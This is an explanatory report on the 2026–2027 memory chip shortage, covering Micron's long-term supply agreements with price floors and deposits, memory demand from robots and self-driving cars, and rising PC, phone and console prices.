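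Micron keeps the floor prices secret, but Mehrotra said they would give it a gross margin well above the highest of any past cycle, about 61%. In the quarter to late May 2026, Micron's gross margin was 84.9%, so its costs were about 15% of its prices. If costs stayed the same, prices could fall to about 39% of their level that quarter before the margin dropped to 61%, and to about 50% before it dropped to 70%. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, suggested on the call that a 64-gigabyte server module then selling for $1,500 might have a floor of $700, or 47%. Mehrotra would not discuss specific prices, but Sankar's figure fits his description of the margins.

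The floor sets a minimum price, but Micron's margin at that price would still shrink if its costs rose. The company expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to rise as products get more complex and new factories start up.

Customers also put up money at the start of their contracts. By June they had committed $22 billion, about $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. The cash is a security deposit, so customers still pay for every chip, and Micron returns the deposit on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract. If a customer doesn't buy what it promised, Micron can take money from the deposit.

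Until then Micron can spend the cash as it likes, including on factories. It will have to return most of the cash from about mid-2028, when several new factories are due to open and prices may be falling. Micron records the deposits as financing, so they do not add to its free cash flow.

### Who gains when the price moves

Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy a million of these modules a year, with Sankar's $700 floor and a $1,500 ceiling. The table shows what it would pay at three market prices.

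| Market price | Contract price | Customer's yearly bill | Gain compared with the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,950 | $1,500 | $1.5 billion | Customer saves $450 million |
| $1,100 | $1,100 | $1.1 billion | None for either side |
| $400 | $700 | $0.7 billion | Micron receives an extra $300 million |

The first row is probably close to the situation in late 2026. If the module's price has followed the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM since the spring, it has risen 30%, to about $1,950. Customers that signed by June are therefore already paying less than the market price for their contracted volume, and they get chips that other buyers may be unable to find at any price.

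In the last row, the customer may lose more than $300 million, because prices usually collapse when buyers need less memory. If it could use only 600,000 modules, it would still owe $700 million, or about $1,170 for each module used, nearly three times the market price.

### From 16 agreements to 26

Micron announced its first SCAs in June. The next table compares them with the September totals that 鲍 reported.

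| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Remaining performance obligation | about $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Share of Micron's expected revenue | about 25% | more than 35% |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |

The remaining performance obligation (RPO) is contracted revenue for chips that Micron has not yet delivered. Murphy, the finance chief, said in June that Micron calculates it from the minimum volumes and prices in the contracts. S&P Global (2026) describes the $100 billion as the least that Micron could legally enforce. That figure covered only 14 of the 16 agreements, because the other two did not set a price.

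The September figure almost certainly uses minimum prices too. Murphy presented the method as part of the accounting standard Micron follows, and said the total would change each quarter as the company signed contracts and shipped chips. The size of the figure also supports this. At the revenue Micron forecast for the quarter ending in early December, 35% of its sales through 2030 would come to about $365 billion. About three-quarters of SCA revenue has defined pricing terms, which leaves roughly $275 billion. The reported $150 billion is 55% of that, much too low for a count at current prices but reasonable for one at minimum prices.

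Micron therefore expects to earn far more than $150 billion from these contracts, but it can count on only that minimum. Spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, $150 billion is about $35 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Micron's revenue in fiscal 2025, but 14% of the annual revenue implied by its latest quarterly forecast.

Deposits have stayed at just over a fifth of the RPO, so Micron does not seem to have persuaded customers to sign the later agreements by asking for much less security. Mehrotra also said in September that any new prices under discussion for SCAs were higher, in line with the market.

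### What "75% committed" means

The 75% figure covers all commitments for a single year, while the 35% figure covers only SCAs and runs to 2030. In June, Micron's 16 SCAs accounted for about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over the contract period. If SCAs make up about 35% of Micron's sales in 2027, shorter contracts must account for at least another 40 percentage points of the committed output.

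A commitment to buy does not always fix the price. Micron has agreed prices for most of its 2027 HBM, but in other contracts the price can still move with the market, either within a band or freely. The 75% figure is good evidence that Micron will find buyers for its 2027 chips, but weaker evidence of what they will pay.

It is not unusual for Micron to have this much of its output committed in advance. In 2021 the company said annual volume agreements covered more than three-quarters of its revenue. Those agreements did not protect it when demand fell, and revenue dropped from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. The SCAs differ from those agreements in length, price floors and the cash behind them, so they should hold up better.

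Most talks are already about 2028, and some buyers want supply beyond 2030. Micron has signed SCAs that run to 2031 and extended two existing ones by a year.

### Do the contracts end the memory cycle?

Micron's executives say the SCAs will transform its business, and the company predicted in its June results announcement that they will make its performance more durable and predictable. Futurum Research says Micron is using tight supply to push a different commercial model. Customers accepted these terms when they had few alternatives, so the model will not be properly tested until there is a glut.

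Even if every customer pays in full, most of Micron's sales remain exposed to changes in market prices. SCAs cover a little over 35% of expected revenue, and about a quarter of that follows the market price. Only about 26% of expected revenue therefore has defined pricing terms, though Micron hopes to raise this share to about 40%.

The next table estimates how much the price floors would help Micron in a slump. It starts from $100 of sales at spring 2026 prices, on which Micron made about $85 of gross profit. It assumes that floors are 47% of those prices, that every agreement with defined pricing has one, and that costs and volumes stay the same.

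| Fall in market prices | Gross profit with no floors | With floors on 26% of sales | With floors on 40% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $35 | $35 | $35 |
| 75% | $10 | $16 | $19 |

If prices halved, the floors would make no difference, because the market price would still be slightly above them. If prices fell by three-quarters, the present agreements would raise gross profit from $10 to $16, which would still be 82% lower than in spring 2026. The contracts could keep Micron profitable in a slump that would otherwise cause losses, but they would not prevent the slump.

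SCAs may even make a glut more likely. Mehrotra said they give Micron more confidence to invest in new capacity, which is sensible if customers have judged their needs correctly. If several large buyers have reserved too much for fear of running out, Micron will have built factories for demand that doesn't exist. Those buyers would have to pay for their unwanted chips, but the extra capacity would still push down prices for everyone else.

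### Could a customer walk away?

Fortune (2026) reports that customers who abandon their agreements do not get their money back. Sadana said more precisely that Micron can deduct from the deposit if a customer doesn't buy, that this is only one of its remedies, and that the customer still owes the rest.

The deposit would not always be enough to keep a customer in the contract. The cloud company in the example has promised to pay at least $3.5 billion over five years, and a deposit in the same proportion as Micron's total would be about $750 million. If the market price fell to $400 with two years left, the customer would save $600 million by buying the same modules on the market. If Micron had already returned half of the deposit by then, the customer would lose only the other $375 million. Micron would have to rely on its right to claim the rest of the money.

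Courts enforce such contracts, but a supplier can collect only what the customer is able to pay. During a shortage in the 2000s, a subsidiary of the German solar company SolarWorld signed take-or-pay contracts with Hemlock Semiconductor, an American producer of the purified silicon used in solar panels and chips. Prices then collapsed and the subsidiary stopped buying. In 2016 an American court awarded Hemlock $793 million, but SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

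A financially healthy customer is more likely to ask for new terms than to default. In 2021 the American chipmaker Microchip gave priority to customers that placed a year's worth of orders they could not cancel. When demand weakened in 2023, it let some of them delay or cancel deliveries anyway, because it wanted to keep their business.

At a conference in Austin on 18 November, an interviewer asked Mehrotra to imagine that demand for AI chips fell 10–15% in 2029 and that customers threatened to take their future business elsewhere unless Micron released them from their agreements (권, 2026, *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*). Mehrotra replied that customers' executives and purchasing departments had considered the agreements thoroughly before signing, that the take-or-pay terms were strong, and that he did not think customers could get out of them.

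If Micron enforced its contract with a large cloud company, it could lose that company's orders for the next generation of memory. In a glut, when the customer could easily buy from Samsung or SK Hynix, Micron might prefer to let the customer spread its purchases over more years or pay less. The deposits and Micron's legal rights would still help it get something in return, which it could not count on under its older agreements.

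The first 16 agreements were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones in the car industry, so most of the $100 billion probably came from the four largest. Fortune calls all four hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), but Micron has said only that some of the signatories are. The largest cloud companies can afford to honour their contracts even in a bad year, but if AI spending fell, several of Micron's main customers would probably want to renegotiate at the same time.

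### Similar contracts at other makers

Samsung and SK Hynix are also signing more long-term contracts with large technology companies, according to 권. TrendForce estimates that long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the DRAM volume that customers buy. Micron's SCAs can account for only about five percentage points of that half, because Micron has about a fifth of the market and price terms cover roughly a quarter of its expected revenue. Most of the rest must come from Samsung and SK Hynix, which suggests that they have gone at least as far as Micron in limiting future prices.

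Their contracts may be less strict than Micron's in other ways. A price cap protects the buyer, but a buyer with a cap may or may not have also accepted a price floor or paid a deposit.

The NAND maker SanDisk reportedly asked some customers in January 2026 to prepay one- to three-year contracts in full. Full prepayment would protect a seller better than Micron's deposits do, because a customer that has already paid saves nothing by breaking the contract. The buyer must also put up much more money at the start, which may explain the shorter terms.

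### What is left for everyone else

Buyers without commitments are competing for less than a quarter of Micron's 2027 output, and they bear most of the risk if production falls short. Suppose Micron plans to make 100 chips and has promised 75 of them. If it makes only 95 and honours its contracts in full, other buyers can get 20 instead of 25, so a 5% drop in output cuts their supply by 20%.

Customers with SCAs may also be bidding for those chips. Sadana said the agreements cover smaller volumes than customers wanted, and that Micron's negotiators spend much of their time explaining that the company cannot offer more.

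Micron considers more than price when selling its remaining output. Sadana said it tries to limit shortages for carmakers and for makers of defence, aerospace, industrial and medical equipment, although they don't get everything they ask for. He said it would be catastrophic if the car industry could build only 50–70% of its vehicles. These markets are relatively small, so Micron can protect them without taking much supply from its larger customers.

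Makers of PCs and phones have less protection. In the spring quarter, the unit that serves them shipped fewer bits than in the quarter before, but its revenue rose 49% because prices were higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, the client business was the only Micron unit to ship less memory in the quarter the article covers. Some consumer companies have SCAs, but smaller brands will find it hard to commit to purchases five years ahead or put up a large deposit.

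A company that wants an SCA now will probably get worse terms than the first customers did. If Micron set the ceiling at the market price again, the module in the example would have a ceiling of about $1,950 instead of $1,500. Signing would still secure supply, but the customer would take on a five-year obligation after prices had risen more than fivefold.

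## Robots and self-driving cars as future buyers of memory

Nine of Micron's first 16 long-term agreements were with car industry companies. Micron expects cars to need much more memory as they take over more of the driving, and it expects humanoid robots to need about as much as the most advanced cars. It calls the AI that controls such machines "physical AI."

### Where the 200-gigabyte figure comes from

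On the September call, according to the translation in 鲍, Mehrotra said that cars at Level 4 and above usually have more than 200 gigabytes of DRAM and several terabytes of storage. He said humanoid robots should have similar needs. The levels come from a scale that carmakers and regulators use. Tom's Hardware's *Micron predicts that cars will need 300GB of RAM* also explains the lower levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
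|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatically, apart from warnings and emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either speed or steering | Does the rest |
| 2 | Controls both speed and steering | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within a set area or set conditions | Nothing there; the car may have no driver |
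| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

"Level 2+" is an industry label for the more capable Level 2 systems, such as those that allow hands-free driving on motorways. Driverless taxis are Level 4, and no Level 5 car is on sale.

Micron's 200-gigabyte figure describes cars, and the company estimated robots' needs only by comparison with them. Some coverage applied the figure directly to robots, which is a reasonable reading. TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* reported that robots would need "200GB+ of memory per unit come 2030", and TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) reported at least around 200 gigabytes for each humanoid.

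The figure for cars has also changed. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) put the average car at about 16 gigabytes of DRAM and a Level 4 car at over 300. Micron gave no number for robots then, but predicted that their computers would rival those of a high-end Level 4 car. TrendForce noted that this implied around 300 gigabytes. Micron's two figures for Level 4 cars don't conflict, because both are minimums, but the minimum fell by a third in six months.

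In June Mehrotra made a different comparison. He said that a humanoid carries ten times as much memory as an average Level 2+ car, as 杨 (2026) reported in *手握千亿美元保底长单*. What that means in gigabytes depends on which of Micron's figures for cars is right:

- In September, Mehrotra said Level 4 cars have over ten times the memory of today's Level 2+ and Level 3 cars. If a Level 4 car has 200 gigabytes, a Level 2+ car has at most 20, and a robot with ten times that has about 200.
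- In June, he said cars at Level 2+ and above have over five times the memory and storage of an ordinary car. If an ordinary car has the 16 gigabytes that Micron gave in March, a Level 2+ car has about 80, and a robot has about 800.

Micron may have counted all the memory in the car in some statements and only the driving computer's memory in others. Its most recent figure is 200 gigabytes, but its numbers are consistent with anything from 200 to 800.

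### Why a robot needs its own memory

Robot makers run at least the models that control movement on a computer inside the robot. A robot that is losing its balance has to react within a few hundredths of a second, and it can't stop working whenever its wireless connection drops. A chatbot can run in a distant data centre because its user will wait a second for an answer.

In February 2025 the American company Figure described a two-part model for its humanoids. One part has 7 billion weights and interprets camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. The other has 80 million weights and adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second. At two bytes per weight, the two parts together take up about 14 gigabytes.

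Sensor data also takes up memory. An uncompressed colour image from a high-definition camera is about 6 megabytes, so six cameras taking 30 images a second produce 1.1 gigabytes a second. Storing the last ten seconds of images would take 11 gigabytes, although a robot can compress or discard most of them.

These examples come to about 25 gigabytes, far less than 200. Micron's forecast therefore depends on robots running much larger models, or several at once, and keeping more of what they have seen and done in memory. That is plausible if they are to do varied work in homes and factories. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* attributes the tenfold difference to the narrow job of a Level 2+ car, whose memory mainly holds driver-assistance programs, recent sensor data and driving records.

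Battery capacity limits how much computing power and memory a robot can use. Figure's latest humanoid carries about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for around five hours. Over that time, a robot computer drawing 130 watts would use more than a quarter of the energy, leaving less for movement. In *Beyond Autonomy*, a Micron talk at a robotics conference, Tiku (2026) said that the processor, memory and storage all share a tight limit on power and heat.

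### Robot computers on sale in 2026

Many robot makers buy a ready-made computer from Nvidia's Jetson range. The table compares four of them, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Computer | DRAM | Share of 200 gigabytes | Reading speed | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 gigabytes | 8% | 102 gigabytes a second | 40 watts |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 gigabytes | 32% | 205 gigabytes a second | 60 watts |
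| Jetson T4000 | 64 gigabytes | 32% | 273 gigabytes a second | 70 watts |
| Jetson T5000 | 128 gigabytes | 64% | 273 gigabytes a second | 130 watts |

A humanoid with two T5000 computers would have more than 200 gigabytes of memory, so Micron's figure is plausible for an expensive robot at the end of the decade. The electronics distributor Avnet advertises Micron memory for robots in sizes from 4 to 256 gigabytes, but that range doesn't indicate how much robots typically contain.

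More memory capacity would not help much without faster memory. Reading 200 gigabytes at 273 gigabytes a second takes about 0.7 seconds, so a single model of that size could produce a new action only once or twice a second if it used all its weights each time. A designer could instead use the capacity for several smaller models, or for one that uses only some of its weights at each step.

Price is another obstacle while the shortage lasts. At $1.90 a gigabit, 200 gigabytes of DRAM costs about $3,000, up from $400 at the old price of 25 cents. The American company 1X launched its household humanoid, NEO, in late 2025 at $20,000. A company selling robots at that price has good reason to manage with less memory, as server makers have.

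Memory makers are already designing for this market. *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in October that Micron was developing a memory architecture for humanoids. Samsung and SK Hynix have similar projects, and the companies are also working on storage for robots and self-driving cars. The aim is to process sensor data within the limits of battery power. On the September call, Mehrotra said several physical AI customers were testing samples of Micron's next products. These efforts show that all three makers take robots seriously, but customers can test samples years before they place large orders.

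### How much memory a million robots would need

A million robots with 200 gigabytes of DRAM each would need 0.2 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), or about 0.4% of the DRAM sold in a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Buyers spent $193 billion on DRAM that quarter, which at the average price of $1.90 a gigabit bought about 12.7 exabytes, or 51 exabytes at a yearly rate.

They are also a long way off. The research firm Omdia put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, and IDC put them at about 18,000. TechSpot gives forecasts for 2030 from 250,000 to 1.2 million a year. Goldman Sachs's 2024 forecast was near the bottom of that range, and Bank of America's 2025 forecast was 1 million. The next table assumes 200 gigabytes for every robot, which is too much for most robots sold in 2025. The last column is based on the roughly 75 terabytes of DRAM in one Nvidia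 Vera Rubin rack.

| Humanoids a year | DRAM needed | Share of current DRAM output | AI racks with the same amount of DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (2025, higher estimate) | 0.004 exabytes | 0.007% | 48 |
| 250,000 (2030, low forecast) | 0.05 exabytes | 0.1% | 670 |
| 1 million (2030, Bank of America) | 0.2 exabytes | 0.4% | 2,700 |
| 1.2 million (2030, high forecast) | 0.24 exabytes | 0.5% | 3,200 |

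At around 200 kilowatts each, 2,700 racks would draw a little over half a gigawatt, less than some individual AI sites now under construction. Even with 800 gigabytes each, the robots in the high forecast for 2030 would need less than 2% of current memory output, and output will have grown by then.

The result is similar for storage. A million robots with 4 terabytes each would need 4 exabytes of NAND, while the world produces on the order of 1,000 exabytes a year.

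Humanoids are a small part of the robot market, but other robots need less memory per machine. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. *The rise of smarter robots and why memory is becoming their superpower*, a Micron article published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, describes industrial robots as fixed-function machines for repetitive tasks.

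### Too late for the 2027–2028 shortage

If humanoid robot shipments grew at a steady rate from 18,000 in 2025 to 1.2 million in 2030, the highest forecast, they would reach about 224,000 in 2028. Those robots would need 0.045 exabytes of DRAM, or about five hours of world production if output grows 24% a year until then, as Micron roughly expects.

Small shortfalls move memory prices a lot, but even a million robots would raise DRAM prices by only about 3% at the elasticity of 0.15 from the earlier example. According to TechSpot, Mehrotra told CNBC in August that demand for memory chips was 50% higher than supply. If that holds for DRAM, the existing gap is about 25 exabytes a year, more than a hundred times what a million robots would use.

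Robots may add to memory demand sooner through data centres, where companies train and test the models that control them. A hundred Vera Rubin racks hold as much DRAM as 37,500 robots with 200 gigabytes each. That is about twice as many robots as the higher estimate of humanoid shipments in 2025. Micron would count the memory in those racks as data-centre demand.

Level 4 cars are also too few to affect memory demand much yet. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, had about 2,500 at the end of 2025. If each car had 300 gigabytes of DRAM, the fleet would contain as much as ten AI racks.

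Cars with drivers matter more for memory demand. Mehrotra said in June that the share of cars at Level 2+ or above would more than double in 2026 to over 20%, and pass 40% by 2030. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, so going from 20% to 40% means 18 million more of these cars a year. If each needs 64 gigabytes more than an ordinary car (80 instead of 16), they add 1.2 exabytes of yearly demand. September's comparison implies lower figures, roughly 20 gigabytes instead of 4, which would add 0.3 exabytes. Either amount is more than a million humanoids would need, but it builds up over four years and is still a small part of the market.

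So far, carmakers have suffered from the shortage more than they have caused it, and some have responded by securing supply in advance. In July, General Motors made an agreement with Micron that covers low-power DRAM and two kinds of flash memory, according to S&P Global (2026). A robot maker could also reserve chips before it needs them, but at these volumes the order would hardly affect other buyers.

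### Could robots keep prices high if AI spending fell?

According to TechSpot's headline, Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high "even if the AI bubble pops", but the article cites no Micron remarks about a fall in AI spending. The article also says Micron expects physical AI to become a bigger source of demand than AI data centres. In 鲍's translation, Mehrotra said only that physical AI could become an important source of demand by the end of the decade. According to AllMind, he had said in June that robotics and other uses would increasingly "complement" growth driven by data centres.

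Robots could not make up for a fall in data-centre demand this decade. In March, Micron expected data centres to account for more than half of the industry's demand in bits in 2026. If they take half of the 51 exabytes of DRAM and cut their purchases by 10%, the market loses about 2.5 exabytes. To replace that, robot makers would have to sell nearly 13 million more humanoids a year, over ten times the highest forecast for 2030.

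Micron's claim is more credible over a longer period. Mehrotra has predicted a "sustained, substantial multi-decade memory demand cycle" from humanoid robots, and Morgan Stanley expects about 930 million of them to be in use by 2050. If owners replaced a tenth of those each year and each new robot had 200 gigabytes of DRAM, the replacements would need about 19 exabytes a year, more than a third of current output. A forecast that far ahead is little more than a guess. Micron also benefits if investors believe that demand for memory will outlast the data-centre boom.

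## What the shortage does to PCs, phones and games consoles

Makers of PCs, phones and consoles need far more memory than robot makers do, and many of them lack the long-term contracts that protect the largest cloud companies. Shoppers are paying much of the cost. In the fourth quarter of 2026, the average PC cost 34.8% more than a year earlier and the average phone 42.1% more, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Brecher reports in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*. Windows laptops in North America cost 60.5% more.

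### From the contract price to the shop price

A rise in memory contract prices takes months to reach shops because PC makers hold chips they bought earlier, and a finished laptop may spend weeks at sea and more weeks in a warehouse. Makers can lengthen the delay by stocking up. In February, IDC (2026) described them rushing to ship PCs before higher memory prices took full effect.

Gartner (2026), another research firm, estimates that memory made up 16% of the cost of a PC's parts in 2025. Suppose a laptop that year had $500 of parts, including $80 of memory, and sold for $750. The table assumes that six months pass between buying the chips and selling the laptop, that all memory follows the midpoints of TrendForce's contract price forecasts, and that the laptop's price rises by exactly the extra cost of the memory. It also assumes that contract prices stop rising in December 2026.

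| Quarter | Contract price (July–September 2025 = 1) | Memory cost in laptops on sale | Shop price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 2.8 | $80 | $750 |
| April–June 2026 | 4.6 | $118 | $788 |
| July–September 2026 | 5.3 | $227 | $897 |
| October–December 2026 | 5.9 | $365 | $1,035 |
| January–March 2027 | 5.9 | $421 | $1,091 |
| April–June 2027 | 5.9 | $474 | $1,144 |

The shop price keeps rising for six months after the contract price stops, so shoppers would notice any relief late. In the fourth quarter of 2026 the laptop costs 38% more than at the start of the year, close to IDC's 34.8% for all PCs. The two figures are close partly by luck, because IDC's average also rises when cheap models disappear.

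Memory's share of the parts bill reaches 46% in that quarter. Gartner had expected a peak of 23%, which implies that memory costs would rise by only 57%. The true share is probably in between, because large PC makers pay less than published prices, many bought memory early, and some now put less of it in their PCs.

A maker facing the extra $285 in the fourth quarter has several choices:

| Choice | Shop price | Consequence |
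|---|---|---|
| Pass on the extra cost | $1,035 | Some buyers keep their old laptop |
| Keep the usual percentage markup | $1,178 | More of them do |
| Halve the memory and storage | $852 | The laptop is slower and fills up sooner |
| Hold the price | $750 | The parts alone cost $785 |

A maker can also delay or drop the product. Makers of cheap PCs have the least flexibility, and 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026) lists their options as raising prices, cutting back on other hardware and offering fewer cheap models. Itdaily's *IDC expects sharp decline in PC sales* reports that IDC expects lighter configurations.

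Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small single-board computers, sells the same board with different amounts of memory, so its prices show the effect of the shortage unusually clearly. Between late 2025 and February 2026, it raised the price of the 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 from $120 to $205 but left the 1-gigabyte version at $45.

The price of memory sold on its own changes faster than the price of laptops, because the companies that assemble it buy many of their chips at spot prices. One popular 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit from the Taiwanese brand G.Skill went from a little over $200 in September 2025 to about $600 in November. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip reached $48 a year later, so the 32 chips in such a kit would then have cost about $1,540. Drive prices have also risen. The average price of NAND, the memory used in drives, rose 63% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with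 47% for DRAM, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

### PCs: a quiet first half, then a steep fall

IDC (2026) reported in June that PC shipments grew 3% in the first quarter of 2026 because companies and households bought early to avoid higher prices. Shipments fell 3.8% in the second quarter. In the third, they fell 20.1% to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Shops and distributors had stocked up in the spring and needed few new machines.

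These figures count PCs that makers ship to shops and distributors, so they exaggerate the swing in what people bought. The full year is a better guide. IDC's forecasts for it worsened quickly:

| Date of forecast | PC shipments in 2026 | Average PC price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | down 2.4% | – |
| December 2025, worst case | down nearly 9% | up 6–8% in 2026 |
| March 2026 | down 11.3% | – |
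| June 2026 | – | up 17% in 2026 |
| December 2026 | down 13.9% | up 34.8% in the fourth quarter, and 15.7% more in 2027 |

The earlier rows come from Ubrani and Reith's *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3% as Memory Shortages* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *IDC warns PC market could shrink up to 9 percent in 2026*, and Swain. Within a year, conditions were worse than IDC's worst case. If the June estimate for 2026 was right, the average PC in 2027 will cost about 35% more than in 2025. That estimate was probably too low, given how fast prices rose at the end of the year.

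Total spending has held up better than unit sales. In July, Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) noted that PC revenue was climbing because makers were raising prices faster than demand was falling. The largest companies have gained most. CBINEWS's *IDC* (2026) reports that Lenovo's revenue from PCs and other devices rose 26%, and that IDC expects Apple, Dell, HP and Lenovo to use their size to secure memory, which could force weaker rivals to merge or leave the market.

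Third-quarter shipments don't yet show small brands losing ground. The top three PC makers shipped 11.6 million fewer machines than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. IDC counted a fall of about 15.8 million across the whole market, so the top three accounted for nearly three-quarters of it, although they normally ship only about 60% of PCs. Their shipments may have fallen further because they stocked shops more heavily in the spring. IDC's warning is about who can still buy memory in 2027, so one quarter's shipments can't confirm or refute it.

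Apple has moved in both directions. In March 2026 it dropped the $999 MacBook Air with 256 gigabytes of storage and started the range at $1,099 with 512. The same week it introduced the MacBook Neo, a $599 laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Jitesh Ubrani, a research director at IDC, says in Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026* that competition from the Neo is keeping some cheap laptops on sale, though he still expects average prices to rise. (The headline does not fit IDC's count of first-quarter shipments, which were higher than a year before.)

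Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. Yet some shops were selling laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for less than $500 in the 2026 holiday season (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). At September's contract price, the memory chips in such a laptop would cost $384. The offers make sense only if makers bought the memory much earlier or much more cheaply. Brecher reports that IDC expects these older stocks of memory and drives to run out before Christmas 2027.

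### Phones: the cheapest models disappear

The same amount of memory is a much larger part of a cheap phone's cost than of an expensive one's. At the old price of 25 cents a gigabit, the 4 gigabytes in a $100 phone cost $8, and at the new price of $1.90 they cost $61. The 12 gigabytes in a $1,000 phone went from $24 to $182. That is a larger increase in dollars, but the maker of the expensive phone could recover it by raising the price 16%, while the maker of the cheap one would have to raise its price by more than half. These figures use average prices across all DRAM, and the older memory in cheap phones may cost less.

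Makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, but the segment shrank by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). Gartner expected buyers of basic phones to leave the market five times as fast as buyers of premium ones in 2026. Some buy second-hand phones instead, and others keep the phone they have.

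IDC's December forecast shows the decline continuing through 2027. The next table combines figures from Gangwar, TechSpot, GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The 2025 phone price and the 2025 and 2028 PC totals are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
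| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million | 982 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | about 180 million | – |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 | – |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million | about 236 million |

Shipments of phones under $200 fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027, while total phone shipments fall by only 314 million, so shipments of phones above $200 must rise by 39 million. Some of the phones above $200 will be models that used to cost $180 and now cost $220.

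The average phone price rises by half over those two years, partly because cheap phones make up a smaller share of sales, which raises the average even if no price changes. The price of a given model should therefore rise by less than half. If phones under $200 sold for an average of $130 in 2025, the rest would have averaged about $690. At those same prices, the 2027 mix of phones would average about $585, so the change in mix would account for nearly 60% of the increase to $682. This somewhat overstates the effect of the mix, because it treats a phone whose price has crossed $200 as a different phone. Gangwar reports that IDC expects every major brand to raise the prices of individual models by 10–30%.

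Android brands sell most of the world's cheap phones, so the shortage hurts them the most. IDC expects Android shipments to fall 21.4% in 2026 and another 15.8% in 2027, but iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027. It expects a 20.1% drop in the Middle East and Africa in 2027 and a 4.5% drop in Western Europe, where more people buy expensive phones and pay for them in instalments. It forecasts a 16.2% drop in China, where phone sales during the November shopping festival were already 22% lower than a year earlier.

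Analysts disagree about how far phone shipments will fall in 2027. Counterpoint expects a 6% fall and IDC 12.6%, though Counterpoint also expects makers to cut models and change how much memory they fit. In December, IDC reduced its forecast fall for 2026 to 14%, from 16.7% in August, but cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. The 2026 revision adds about 35 million phones, so roughly half of the cut to 2027 may reflect phones that makers shipped earlier than IDC had expected.

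IDC attributes both declines mainly to AI data centres. In December 2025, IDC (2025) described wafer supply as a zero-sum game, in which wafers used for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are unavailable for phones and laptops. That is accurate for phone memory, but HBM affects laptop SSDs only indirectly.

### Crucial and the 88% margin

Micron used to sell directly to people who build or upgrade their own PCs, through its Crucial brand. On 3 December 2025 it announced that it would leave that business after 29 years and stop shipping Crucial products to shops and distributors by the end of February 2026. It promised to honour existing warranties. Sadana, the chief business officer, said the decision would improve supply for larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets.

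Closing Crucial removed a large brand from stores and left fewer chips for home upgrades, though it did not reduce the total supply, because Micron could sell the same output to other customers. Moore, the Micron marketing vice president, has argued that the company still serves consumers through the PC makers it supplies. Most people do get their memory inside a finished device, but supplying PC makers does little for someone who wants to add 16 gigabytes to an old computer.

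Ten months after the announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that Micron's margin on "consumer memory" was 88%, up from 29% a year earlier. The figure is the operating margin of Micron's mobile and client unit, which sells mainly to phone and PC makers. Its products include low-power DRAM for smartphones and SSDs for PCs. The margin is for the quarter that ended on 3 September 2026, about six months after Crucial shipments stopped. It is therefore a poor guide to the profit on a memory kit in a shop, which also depends on the module brand's and retailer's markups.

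The unit's results show how much device makers are paying. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, as 박 reported, up from about $3.8 billion a year earlier. The margins above imply that its operating profit rose from $1.1 billion to $11.5 billion, while its costs fell from about $2.7 billion to $1.6 billion.

The 40% fall in costs almost certainly means that the unit shipped much less memory. If its cost per bit was unchanged, it shipped about 40% fewer bits than a year earlier. If cost per bit fell 15%, it shipped about 30% fewer. In either case, its price per bit would have risen five- to sixfold, in line with TrendForce's contract prices. The estimate is rough because Micron may have changed how it divides research spending among its units, and the end of Crucial may explain some of the drop in volume. Still, it suggests that phone and PC makers lost supply over the whole year, not only in the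 latest quarter.

### Consoles

Console makers can't reduce the memory in their machines because developers write games for a fixed amount. A new PlayStation 5 with half the memory would fail to run many existing games. Console makers also tend to sell hardware at a thin margin and earn their profit from games and subscriptions, so they have little room to absorb higher costs.

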